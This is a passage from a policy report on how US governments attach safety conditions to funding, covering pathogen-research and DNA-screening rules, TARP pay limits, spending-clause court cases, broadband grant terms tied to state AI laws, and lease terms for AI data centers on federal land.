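NIH used a renewal to add a safety condition two years into a project, which few of the governments in the earlier cases managed. It then did little to check whether EcoHealth was complying. In January 2025, more than eight years after NIH wrote the condition, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

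### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy on risky pathogen research, to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it. A year's notice helps universities prepare, but it also lets a new administration cancel a rule before it takes effect.

The order also restricted existing grants much more strongly than the 2014 pause did. According to an NIH notice quoted by the University of Maine's research compliance office, NIH would terminate support for what the order called "dangerous gain-of-function research" if foreign entities ran the projects in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend other such projects at least until the new policy was in place.

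NIH suspended 40 projects. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute from 虎嗅网, reports that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and that others involved antibodies with no direct link to a pathogen. As in 2014, officials acted before they had a precise definition, and they suspended work that may not have been especially risky.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, took more than fourteen months to complete and replaces the 2024 policy and the frameworks of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Earlier rules concentrated on listed agents or on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The new policy covers any biological agent. It bars federal money for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, or has a substantial risk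 of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent panel must first recommend any research that only might lead to one of these outcomes.

Scientists make the initial judgment about whether the rules apply and must attest to it in writing. This duty continues if the work changes. Scientists who find that their funded research may have come under the rules must stop the work immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. Each year, the panel may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists attested that the rules did not apply. These audits address one weakness of the 2017 framework, under which a proposal received no further review if NIH staff did not forward it.

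By late 2026 the policy was only partly in operation. The text sets the deadline for agency guidance at 120 days in one passage and 180 days in another, so it falls on either November 17, 2026 or January 16, 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed in July that the 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the panel exist. By July the suspended projects had lost about a year, a quarter of a four-year grant.

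The penalties are much larger than the grant. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Agencies may also count one researcher's violation against the whole institution. Every award must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times what it lost to fraud, plus a fine for each false claim. If a laboratory drew $1 million after a knowingly false attestation, its institution could owe as much as $3 million plus the fines. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government can't make a requirement material simply by labeling it so, but the label probably strengthens the government's case.

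In the bargaining model, these terms raise S far above the unpaid balance and keep it there after the money has been paid out. As with a full clawback, p may fall. A university that receives $200 million a year in life sciences funding could lose $1 billion over five years, and officials are unlikely to impose that for one scientist's mistake. Universities may still not want to take the chance, so the more likely effect is that cautious administrators will discourage any project that might put that funding at risk, including useful ones.

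Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for tighter control of this research, told the same Chinese outlet that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Other specialists warned in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the limits could leave the country less ready for an outbreak. The critics object to the policy's lack of clarity as much as its severity. A hospital inspector in 1966 could see whether patients shared a ward, but two competent biologists may disagree about what an experiment is likely to produce. The policy tries to limit such disagreement by excluding outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, but this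 still leaves much to judgment. Similar vagueness had frightened companies away from NIH's pricing clause.

The policy also covers more privately funded work than the 1976 guidelines did, although its limits are nearly the same. Institutions with federal life sciences money must look for risky research that others fund on their premises, and report it to their main federal funder each year. The government only encourages institutions without such money to adopt similar checks, warning that those that don't may find it harder to win federal funds later. A company that never intends to apply for those funds can ignore the warning. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such risky research would take a new law.

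### Buying DNA from suppliers that screen

Laboratories can order custom DNA, and they can now also make it themselves with a benchtop machine. Governments worry that someone could use either route to obtain part of a dangerous pathogen. Most laboratories buy from companies that receive no research grants, so the government has tried to influence those companies by attaching conditions to their customers' grants. It used a similar method with electronic health records, where hospitals could claim a subsidy only for certified software.

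Requiring sellers to screen their orders took much longer than writing down what they should do.

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | HHS recommends that suppliers of double-stranded DNA screen orders for sequences of 200 base pairs or more from regulated agents | Voluntary |
| 2023 | HHS extends its advice to other kinds of synthetic DNA and RNA, benchtop machines and sequences of 50 nucleotides | Voluntary |
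| April 2024 | The White House science office (OSTP) issues a framework telling agencies to require screened suppliers | Condition of federal research funds, due to start in stages |
| April 26, 2025 | Customers' duties under the framework due to begin | Nine days later the executive order calls for a replacement |
| November 5, 2026 | The White House issues a national screening policy | Binding in phases |
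| October 2027 | Policy due to be fully in force | Condition of federal life sciences funds |

The first two rows draw on *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) originally gave agencies 180 days to impose the requirement, and the April 2025 date appears in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Suppliers had already written the 2010 advice into an industry standard, which they updated in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Officials therefore had a tested practice to build on, so the delay can't be explained by their not knowing what to require.

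Under the November 2026 policy, anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from suppliers on an official list. To be listed, a supplier must submit every order of 50 nucleotides or more to an approved screening service, check who its customers are, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening services. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the journal Science.

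The penalties match those for pathogen research, including liability under the False Claims Act and up to five years without federal funds. They should be easier to apply, because an official can compare a purchase record with a list. A laboratory gives up so little by changing supplier (C is very low) that even a modest chance of losing a grant should be enough to make it comply. This is probably the best match in this field between a safety requirement and the means of enforcing it.

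The policy has two weak points. One is that NIST has to write the standards and test the services in a short time, and its duties are subject to available funding, which Endy doubts will be sufficient. The other is that private laboratories, companies and individuals remain free to buy from anyone. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, point out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Suppliers that also sell to federal grantees may decide to screen everyone. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may even adopt screening in order to sell in the United States.

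Many of the companies that would have to comply want a law that covers everyone. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Washington think tank FAI, introduces an open letter calling for one, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates and the heads of several AI companies. The manufacturers have a commercial reason as well as a public one, since firms that screen carefully now compete with firms that save money by not doing so. A statute would also be harder for a later administration to undo. Two bipartisan bills were before Congress in November 2026.

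A rule covering all sales would still miss the benchtop machines that laboratories already own. Under the new policy, new machines may run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorized, apart from limited offline use, but Gronvall notes that many older machines without this safeguard remain in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back the old machines or offer trade-ins but does not require it. It could still make retiring them a condition of the owners' next grants.

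## Adding conditions after an award

An agency can add a condition when a grant comes up for renewal without changing anything it has already agreed to. But governments sometimes change the terms partway through an award, by passing a law or rewriting a program's rules. Recipients that object can return the support or sue. Large American banks returned the money in 2009, while states have more often sued. The Supreme Court's rulings in the states' cases are the best guide to whether federal officials could lawfully rewrite the terms of a $42 billion broadband program.

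### Banks that gave the money back

In October 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks with part of a $700 billion rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). By the end of the month it had put $115 billion into eight of the largest, including $25 billion each into JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Wells Fargo. The shares were preferred stock, which paid the government a 5 percent dividend for five years and 9 percent after that.

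The banks accepted mild limits on executive pay at the start. They also signed an agreement that let the Treasury change the terms on its own to comply with any later federal statute, so they agreed in advance to changes they could not foresee.

The stimulus law of February 17, 2009, which also paid for electronic health records, tightened the pay limits on banks that had already received federal money. A bank that had received $500 million or more could not pay bonuses to its five most senior executives or its next 20 best-paid employees. The main exception was restricted stock worth up to a third of a person's total pay. The law also made it easier for banks to leave the program by removing a rule that they could repay within the first three years only with money raised by selling new shares.

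| Date in 2009 | Who repaid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 17 | Ten large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley | About $68 billion |
| December 9 | Bank of America | $45 billion |
| December 23 | Wells Fargo | $25 billion |
| December 23 | Citigroup (part of its support) | $20 billion |

Several banks openly disliked the pay rules. Signature Bank of New York, which returned $120 million at the end of March, said they would make it harder to recruit. Because Bank of America and Citigroup had received extra help, a Treasury official, Kenneth Feinberg, set the pay of their top employees. In October he cut the cash part by about 90 percent on average across the companies he oversaw. Bank of America was looking for a new chief executive at the time. In 2011 TARP's inspector general reported that the large banks had left the program quickly partly to escape pay limits.

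Linus Wilson and Yan Wendy Wu tested this explanation in *Escaping TARP* (2012). Banks that had paid their chief executives more in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave the program early. The same was true of larger banks, those with more capital and fewer bad loans, and those that had raised private money in 2009. The study accounts for these differences, but high pay could still be linked to something it does not measure, such as good relations with investors. Banks also had other reasons to leave, since they owed the government dividends and customers might think a bank that kept the money was weak.

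The ten banks that repaid in June did so about six weeks after regulators published stress test results, when investors were again willing to buy bank shares. The pay limits probably made banks repay sooner, but few could have repaid if investors had still been unwilling to buy their shares.

Although TARP was not a technology program, it shows how to measure S, the stake in the bargaining model, when a recipient can repay. JPMorgan paid the government $1.25 billion a year on its $25 billion. If private investors would have wanted 7 percent for similar capital, public support was saving the bank $500 million a year, and S was that amount rather than the full $25 billion. S shrank as private money became cheaper. A technology company with a subsidized loan is in the same position once it can refinance.

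A company that has drawn little of its award can avoid a new condition by withdrawing. Withdrawing is much harder for a company that has spent its grant on a half-built factory, because it would have to find the whole sum elsewhere. In either case, withdrawing is easiest for the companies with the strongest finances, so a late condition may bind mainly the weaker ones. A safety requirement would then work poorly if the strongest companies also ran the most hazardous projects. A government can reduce this problem by stating in the first agreement that certain duties continue for some years after repayment.

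### Three Supreme Court cases

The US Constitution lets Congress spend money for the general welfare, and Congress often uses grants to get states to do things it could not order them to do. The Supreme Court compares these grants to contracts, so a state must know what it is accepting and be free to refuse.

In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Congress must state the conditions on its grants to states unambiguously and cannot surprise states with "postacceptance or 'retroactive' conditions." A resident of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities had sued over its dangerous and degrading living conditions. An appeals court ruled for the residents under a 1975 law that gave states grants for disability services and contained a "bill of rights", including a right to appropriate treatment in the least restrictive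 setting. The Supreme Court reversed because Congress had not clearly made the bill of rights a condition of the money. It noted that Pennsylvania had received only $1.6 million under the law in 1976, far too little to pay for the obligations the appeals court had found in it.

*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) was about a new condition on money that states received every year. In 1984 Congress told the transportation secretary to withhold part of the federal highway money of any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The withholding began more than two years later, at 5 percent. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost 7–2.

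Under the majority's tests, the spending must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be clear, relate to a federal interest in the program, and not require anything the Constitution forbids. The majority thought the drinking age was related closely enough to highway safety. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, arguing that Congress could attach conditions on how states build roads but not on who may buy beer. The Court added that an offer could be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion", but considered withholding 5 percent of highway funds mild encouragement. By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21.

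The Court first found such compulsion in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes, had mainly covered groups such as children, pregnant women and people with disabilities. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to cover nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133 percent of the poverty line. The federal government would pay nearly all the cost of the new coverage, but a state that refused could lose all its Medicaid money, including funds for people it already covered.

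Seven justices held that this threat was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head". Federal Medicaid money made up more than 10 percent of the average state's budget, while South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget. The Court declined to say where between these two figures the limit lies.

The government pointed out that Congress had reserved the right to alter or repeal any part of Medicaid, and that it had expanded the program many times. Roberts replied that states accepting that clause could not have expected a change this large, which he considered a new program rather than an adjustment of the old one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought this distinction meaningless, since Congress could have repealed Medicaid and then enacted the larger version. The Court let the expansion stand but allowed states to refuse it without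 losing their existing Medicaid money. By 2025, forty states had accepted the expansion.

Under these cases, Congress has wide freedom to attach terms to new money, some freedom to change the terms of recurring money if states would lose little by refusing, and very little freedom to threaten funding for a large program on which states already depend. The cases don't settle how much an agency can do by itself. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Atlanta considered a pandemic relief law that barred states from using the money to offset tax cuts "directly or indirectly". The judges found the phrase too vague and held that the Treasury could not fix this with a clearer regulation, because Congress itself had to be clear.

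These tests protect states, but a company has to rely on its contract. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count an accounting asset towards their required capital. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and regulators soon seized two of the three institutions whose case reached the Supreme Court. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Court held that Congress could change the rules but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. The clause in the Treasury's contracts with the banks avoided this liability. Most awards lack such a clause, so Commerce needed Intel's signature to amend their agreement.

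### New conditions on existing grants in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has tried to change grant terms on a much larger scale, usually through agencies rather than Congress. In February 2025 NIH announced that it would cap payments for overhead, such as buildings and administration, at 15 percent of a grant's direct costs. The cap covered existing grants and was to start within days. A university with a negotiated rate of 50 percent would have received $150,000 for overhead instead of $500,000 on a project with $1 million in direct costs. But in successive spending laws, Congress had forbidden NIH to change the way it paid overhead. A federal judge in Boston blocked the cap, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026.

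The Department of Transportation tried to add a term to all its grant agreements requiring recipients to help enforce federal immigration law, and a group of states sued. In early November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its authority under the laws creating the grants, acted arbitrarily, and violated the constitutional limits on conditional spending (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). As of December 2025, when Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, was writing, no higher court had decided whether the ruling would stand.

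States and universities have won many of these cases in the trial courts, but winning does not always get the money back. In two emergency rulings in 2025, both decided 5–4, the Supreme Court indicated that a recipient seeking payment under a terminated grant must usually go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to restore a grant. In the second ruling, a different majority of five let a federal district court review the policy behind the terminations. A recipient may therefore have to challenge a new policy in one court and seek payment in another.

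The dispute over the Digital Equity Act, a $2.75 billion program for digital skills, also had a mixed result. According to *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* (Tribble, 2026), a federal judge ruled that President Trump could not end the program on his own. But the judge also held that using race as a factor in the awards was unconstitutional, and programs for ethnic and racial minorities remained halted that September.

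### The broadband program's new terms

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in the 2021 infrastructure law. The program provides $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, divided the money among 56 states and territories in June 2023. Each had to write plans, get NTIA's approval and choose companies to build the networks.

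Two years later, many states had provisionally chosen companies, and some had finished. NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) required every state to cancel its provisional choices and run at least one more round of bidding. States had 90 days to do this and submit a new final plan. NTIA also withdrew its earlier approvals of final plans.

The new rules ended the program's preference for fiber-optic cable, which the agency, not Congress, had added. States could no longer give bidders credit for fair labor practices or affordable service, and had to choose the combination of bids that cost the program least. They could weigh speed of construction or technical quality only among bids within 15 percent of the lowest. If the lowest bid for an area was $2,000 per home, a state could consider those factors only in bids of up to $2,300.

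NTIA argued that the old rules had wasted money. Nevada's plan, for instance, had included 24 areas where each connection would cost at least $100,000. Democrats in Congress said the change favored Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. States were in a weak position to resist because companies had not yet signed final agreements for most of the work. The new rules were also arguably closer to the statute than the old ones, so *Pennhurst* offered states little help. The states complied, and Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that NTIA had approved all the new plans by the end of August 2026.

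In November 2025 NTIA added a more contentious term, Condition 50 of its general award terms. It bars states from enforcing rules on broadband rates or net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all internet traffic equally, against companies that take part in the program. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) describes this as "an enforceable contractual right" for the companies. The protection covers a company's service throughout the state, including areas where it receives no subsidy. NTIA defends the condition as a way to protect the projects by protecting providers' finances. States that alter the required wording in their own contracts put their whole award at risk, according to Telecompetitor's *NTIA tells BEAD subgrantees to flag states that alter required contract language*.

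California had until November 1, 2026 to accept $1.42 billion on these terms, which would bar it from enforcing such rules for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). Consumer advocates urged the state to refuse. Its utilities commission accepted on November 2, but in a letter that reserved its legal objections. The commission wrote that it could not waive its duties under state law or bind other California officials, and that it would sign contracts with providers only after the two sides had resolved their disagreements. NTIA answered that the award terms were the entire agreement. Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, takes the view that the letter preserves California's arguments but leaves the terms unchanged (Dispute Index, 2026, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*).

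California would have trouble proving coercion. Its budget exceeds $300 billion a year, so the award is worth less than half of 1 percent of one year's spending, about the share South Dakota lost in *Dole*. California has a better argument on clarity, because Congress did not tell states that taking broadband money would mean giving up their net neutrality laws. NTIA can reply that the term is plain and that California signed it, but if the Atlanta court's reasoning applies, a plain term from an agency is not enough.

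Some companies have left the program, as the banks left TARP. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees NTIA, said in June 2026 that providers were surrendering their awards one after another because of the agency's changing rules. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said the changes affected about 1 percent of locations and that a dozen states had already found replacements. In November Starlink said it would give up all its BEAD money. *Starlink Giving Up All BEAD Money But Keeping Locations in States* (Hearn, 2026) reports that the company will keep its assigned locations in states that sign NTIA's new uniform contract and quit elsewhere. Starlink objected to state terms on financial reporting and cost allocation. Because its satellites are already in orbit, it can afford to refuse a subsidy more easily than a company that has yet to lay cable.

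### Withholding broadband money over state AI laws

The cheaper bids left about $21 billion of the program unspent. The 2021 law allows states to use BEAD money for purposes besides construction, such as teaching people to use the internet. NTIA approved some of these uses but withdrew its approval in June 2025, and then said it was reviewing them.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. The order also gave NTIA 90 days to issue a notice making states with such laws ineligible for the leftover money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The following sequence draws on a letter from the Office of Senator Luján (2025), Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026), Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) and Keith's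 *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

| Date | What happened to the leftover money |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2025 | NTIA says it assumes states will get to use their savings, though "nothing has been finalized" |
| December 11, 2025 | The executive order ties the money to state AI laws |
| March 6, 2026 | NTIA postpones its guidance, due five days later |
| June 30, 2026 | Roth tells Congress that she has made "no final decision" on AI laws and promises guidance that summer |
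| September 3, 2026 | NTIA opens a new round for homes that earlier rounds missed, and leaves other uses to later guidance |
| September 30, 2026 | Senators from both parties press NTIA for the guidance |

Neenan (2026), *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want 'Course Correction'*, estimates that the new round could use as much as $2.4 billion. Most of the money therefore remained on hold at the end of September, and NTIA had not formally denied any of it to a state because of an AI law.

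If NTIA does refuse, a state would have a strong argument that the agency lacks the authority. Congress set a formula for dividing the money and, as Representative Doris Matsui of California told Roth, did not make it depend on whether a state regulates AI. The executive order tries to connect the two by claiming that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband construction. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, since a law requiring AI companies to publish safety information would hardly affect anyone's ability to lay cable. In *Dole*, those who disagreed with O'Connor could at least link the drinking age to highway money by pointing to young people driving home drunk on federally funded roads.

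The coercion argument is weaker, although Bullock considers it plausible. The leftover money averages about $375 million for each state and territory. For a state with a $50 billion budget, losing that amount would be a one-time loss of less than 1 percent of annual spending. *NFIB* might still help the states if a court read it as a rule against changing a bargain after states had accepted it, regardless of the amount.

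States would also have to overcome two unusual provisions in the 2021 law. One exempts NTIA's decisions on the program from the statute that normally lets courts strike down arbitrary agency action. The other lets courts overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could argue that the provisions protect only decisions within NTIA's authority, but courts rarely accept that argument. The states that beat the Transportation Department therefore had an easier case than states suing over broadband grants would.

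Congress had considered a more straightforward version of the same idea a few months earlier. In June 2025 Senate Republicans proposed adding $500 million to the program and requiring any state that took a share to pause its AI regulation. Only states that accepted the new money would have put their existing broadband funds at risk. The Senate removed the provision before passing the bill. The executive order attempts to impose a similar condition, without a vote, on money that Congress had already allocated.

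Delay may matter more than the eventual ruling. A state generally can't sue until NTIA makes a final decision, and until then a legislature considering an AI law must assume it could lose its broadband money. Poor, rural states need that money most, while California and New York can more easily do without it. The threat may therefore be strongest in states whose governments already prefer to avoid a fight with the administration.

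It is hard to show that the threat has changed any law so far. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on challenges to the original from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these events. But Colorado's governor had criticized the act long before the executive order, and the lawsuits put more immediate pressure on the state than the broadband money did. In late November, with Democrats about to take control of the House, the leading federal bill was moving towards letting stronger state AI laws stand.

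## Public support for AI infrastructure and the conditions attached to it

Withholding the broadband money would take it from states and cost AI companies nothing directly. Governments also support the companies themselves with land, electricity, tax relief and cheap computing time, and could ask for safety measures in return. The clearest attempt to do so was Executive Order 14141, which President Joe Biden signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It lasted 190 days, and no company is known to have signed a lease under it.

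### Land in exchange for secure models

In *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The order defines these as data centers that a company could use, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art.

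The government offered no money. Developers would pay to build and eventually dismantle the data centers. They would also pay for environmental reviews and new power lines, and pay fair market value for the land. In return they would get a large site and, if officials kept to the schedule, all their permits by the end of 2025.

One of the ten lease terms listed in the order required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The standards would protect everything on the site, including model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Commerce Department would choose the standards, and its AI Safety Institute, a small office that tests advanced models, would write new security guidelines for frontier training.

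Companies that owned or operated the data centers would also have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the institute "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of models developed, run or stored at the site. The aim was to assess national security and other significant risks. This was what Bulfone and colleagues call a soft-coded condition, since it set no test for models to pass and gave the institute no power to stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary agreements of this kind in August 2024, so accepting the term would have been a small burden for them.

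Other conditions had less to do with how the models behaved. Tenants had to obtain enough new clean electricity to match their use hour by hour. They had to report who was investing in the project and limit the role of anyone the government considered a security risk. They also had to offer the government access to their models for national security work on terms at least as good as the market's, and to buy, or plan to buy, some of their chips from American factories.

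The security and evaluation duties applied only to the federal site. If a company had trained one model there and the next at its own data center in Texas, its evaluation duty to the institute would have covered only the first, unless it also ran or stored the second on the federal site. The company could therefore have kept its most sensitive work elsewhere.

### How much the order left to officials

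The order told the two secretaries to "require" these terms, but only as far as their legal authority allowed and as far as the terms were consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest, "as appropriate". Presidents often limit orders to what the law allows, because they can't give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. The public interest limit went further, because a secretary who thought the evaluation agreement would slow construction could have decided that it was against the public interest and left it out.

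The criteria for choosing developers were limited in a similar way. Applicants had to submit a plan for security measures and describe the training they expected to do, and officials had to consider their safety and security proposals. But these proposals were one of sixteen criteria, alongside financing, energy efficiency and experience with similar construction, and the order gave them no particular weight.

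A firmer provision gave the Defense Department a year to issue regulations, with penalties, to protect the computing hardware on its sites, and required it to review them at least annually. The Energy Department had to impose substantively the same requirements on its own sites where the law allowed. Regulations can change without a new lease, so the annual review would have let officials respond to new threats.

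The security term's standards were also supposed to draw on guidance written under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. The lease terms formally remained in place for another six months, but the administration responsible for writing the leases had already rejected part of the policy behind those terms.

### What a developer stood to gain

A tenant paying market rent has no discount to lose by refusing a condition. Land is also a tiny part of an AI project's cost. The federal site at Paducah, Kentucky, has about 785 acres available. At an assumed $100,000 an acre, that land would be worth $78.5 million, less than 0.1 percent of the $100 billion that developers plan to invest there.

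Saving time could be worth far more. Suppose a campus is worth $100 billion to its owner when it opens, and the owner discounts future value at 10 percent a year. Opening a year earlier is then worth about $9 billion. A developer would accept a lot of security spending and many evaluations in exchange, provided it believed that building on federal land was faster.

The Department of Energy may have had little power to attach conditions to AI data centers on its land. Its requests for proposals covered current and former nuclear sites, some of them contaminated, and the government offered them "as is, where is", according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. At Idaho National Laboratory, officials told developers to arrange their own electricity, water rights and fiber connections, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door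 to AI data centers and energy projects*. Developers that dislike the terms of a federal lease can also look for private land nearby. In *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, Van Brimmer (2026) counts 12 projects planned in the river's basin, six of them for the largest class of AI data center.

The government therefore had modest bargaining power at the start, but it would have had more once a tenant had built on the land. Like the company with a reactor near Detroit, a tenant with a finished data center would have risked billions of dollars by breaking the lease, if it believed the government would evict it.

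### Revocation before any lease

The Energy Department fell behind the order's schedule almost immediately.

| Deadline | What the order required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites, if possible | Energy lists 16 candidates in April |
| March 31, 2025 | Open competitions for leases, to close within 30 days | Energy asks only for information in April |
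| June 30, 2025 | Announce winners and set rules for leases | Energy has not yet opened a competition |
| January 1, 2026 | Target for starting construction | Order already revoked |
| January 14, 2026 | Defense regulations to protect computing hardware | Order already revoked |
| December 31, 2027 | Target for full operation | Order already revoked |

The Department of Energy said its April notice was "solely for information and planning purposes". It first invited applications on September 8, so it can't have awarded a lease under Biden's order, and the Defense Department isn't known to have signed one either.

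Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, in one sentence of his own order on data centers, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The sentence gives no reason. The new order's stated purpose was to speed up construction "by easing Federal regulatory burdens". The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, also rejected climate policy as a constraint on building data centers.

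These aims explain why the administration dropped the clean-power term, but not why it dropped the security and evaluation terms. The clean-power term was probably the hardest to meet on the order's schedule, since few developers could have secured a gigawatt of new clean electricity, matched hour by hour, by the end of 2027. But the Action Plan itself called for testing frontier models for national security risks and for highly secure data centers for military and intelligence work. The administration may have considered the lease terms unnecessary, or it may simply have discarded the whole document, and its published reasons don't make clear which.

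The new order kept the offer of federal land and directed the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support qualifying projects with loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. Qualifying projects include any data center project to which the sponsor has committed at least $500 million. The order set no model security or evaluation terms for recipients.

The order also removed a point at which officials might have examined a project. Federal aid that covers less than half of a project's cost is now presumed not to give the government substantial control, so the aid alone does not trigger an environmental review. A $10 billion data center could receive a $4.9 billion federal loan without the loan by itself triggering a review.

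Signed leases would have only partly protected Biden's terms. Unless Congress had put those terms in a statute, a later administration could have agreed to release tenants from them, as Commerce released Intel from its milestones.

### Four sites, then a negotiation

The day after the revocation, the Energy Department chose four of its 16 candidate sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It published a separate request for proposals for each between September and November 2025.

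As under Biden, developers would pay for everything and rent the land. In Idaho, the department expected rent mainly in cash and planned three lease periods: 6 to 18 months for development, one to two years for construction, and at least ten years for operation (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). It referred applicants to its loan and grid offices but said that dealings with those offices would not influence a lease. The department therefore gave up a chance to bargain over the land and the loans together, which would have given developers more to lose by refusing a condition.

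The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, announced the Savannah River request on September 30 (NNSA, 2025). The request covered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres, and the agency expected to lease up to about 450 acres for as long as 50 years. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sent people to an information day in December. The competition closed on January 9, 2026.

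Summaries of NNSA's *Request for Proposals* and the accompanying questions and answers list many conditions:

- Applicants had to be American companies with mostly American owners, and officials would review them for foreign influence.
- Every data center had to be linked to new power generation, and NNSA would not consider a proposal without it.
- Tenants had to post a bond to cover the cost of dismantling what they built.
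- Workers would need badges to enter the site, and the agency addressed cybersecurity reviews for network connections.

The summaries mention no duty to protect model weights or to let officials evaluate models. The security terms they mention cover who owns the tenant and the safety of a working nuclear site. Oak Ridge had similar rules on ownership and foreign connections. Foreign-ownership checks overlap with Biden's term on investors, so part of his list survived, but they do little to stop a hacker or an employee from stealing a model.

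A lack of expertise can't explain the omission, because NNSA had already worked with Anthropic to test whether the company's models would reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. The agency was about to become the landlord of a frontier-scale data center, but the request apparently did not link that role to model evaluation.

On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear reactors. The agency stressed that this was not a final award. Any lease depends on negotiations, permits, and "safety and security evaluations", which the agency did not define. *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that DC BLOX, a data center company, is a partner. The center could open between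 early 2028 and early 2030 on the timetable in the requests, with development starting at selection.

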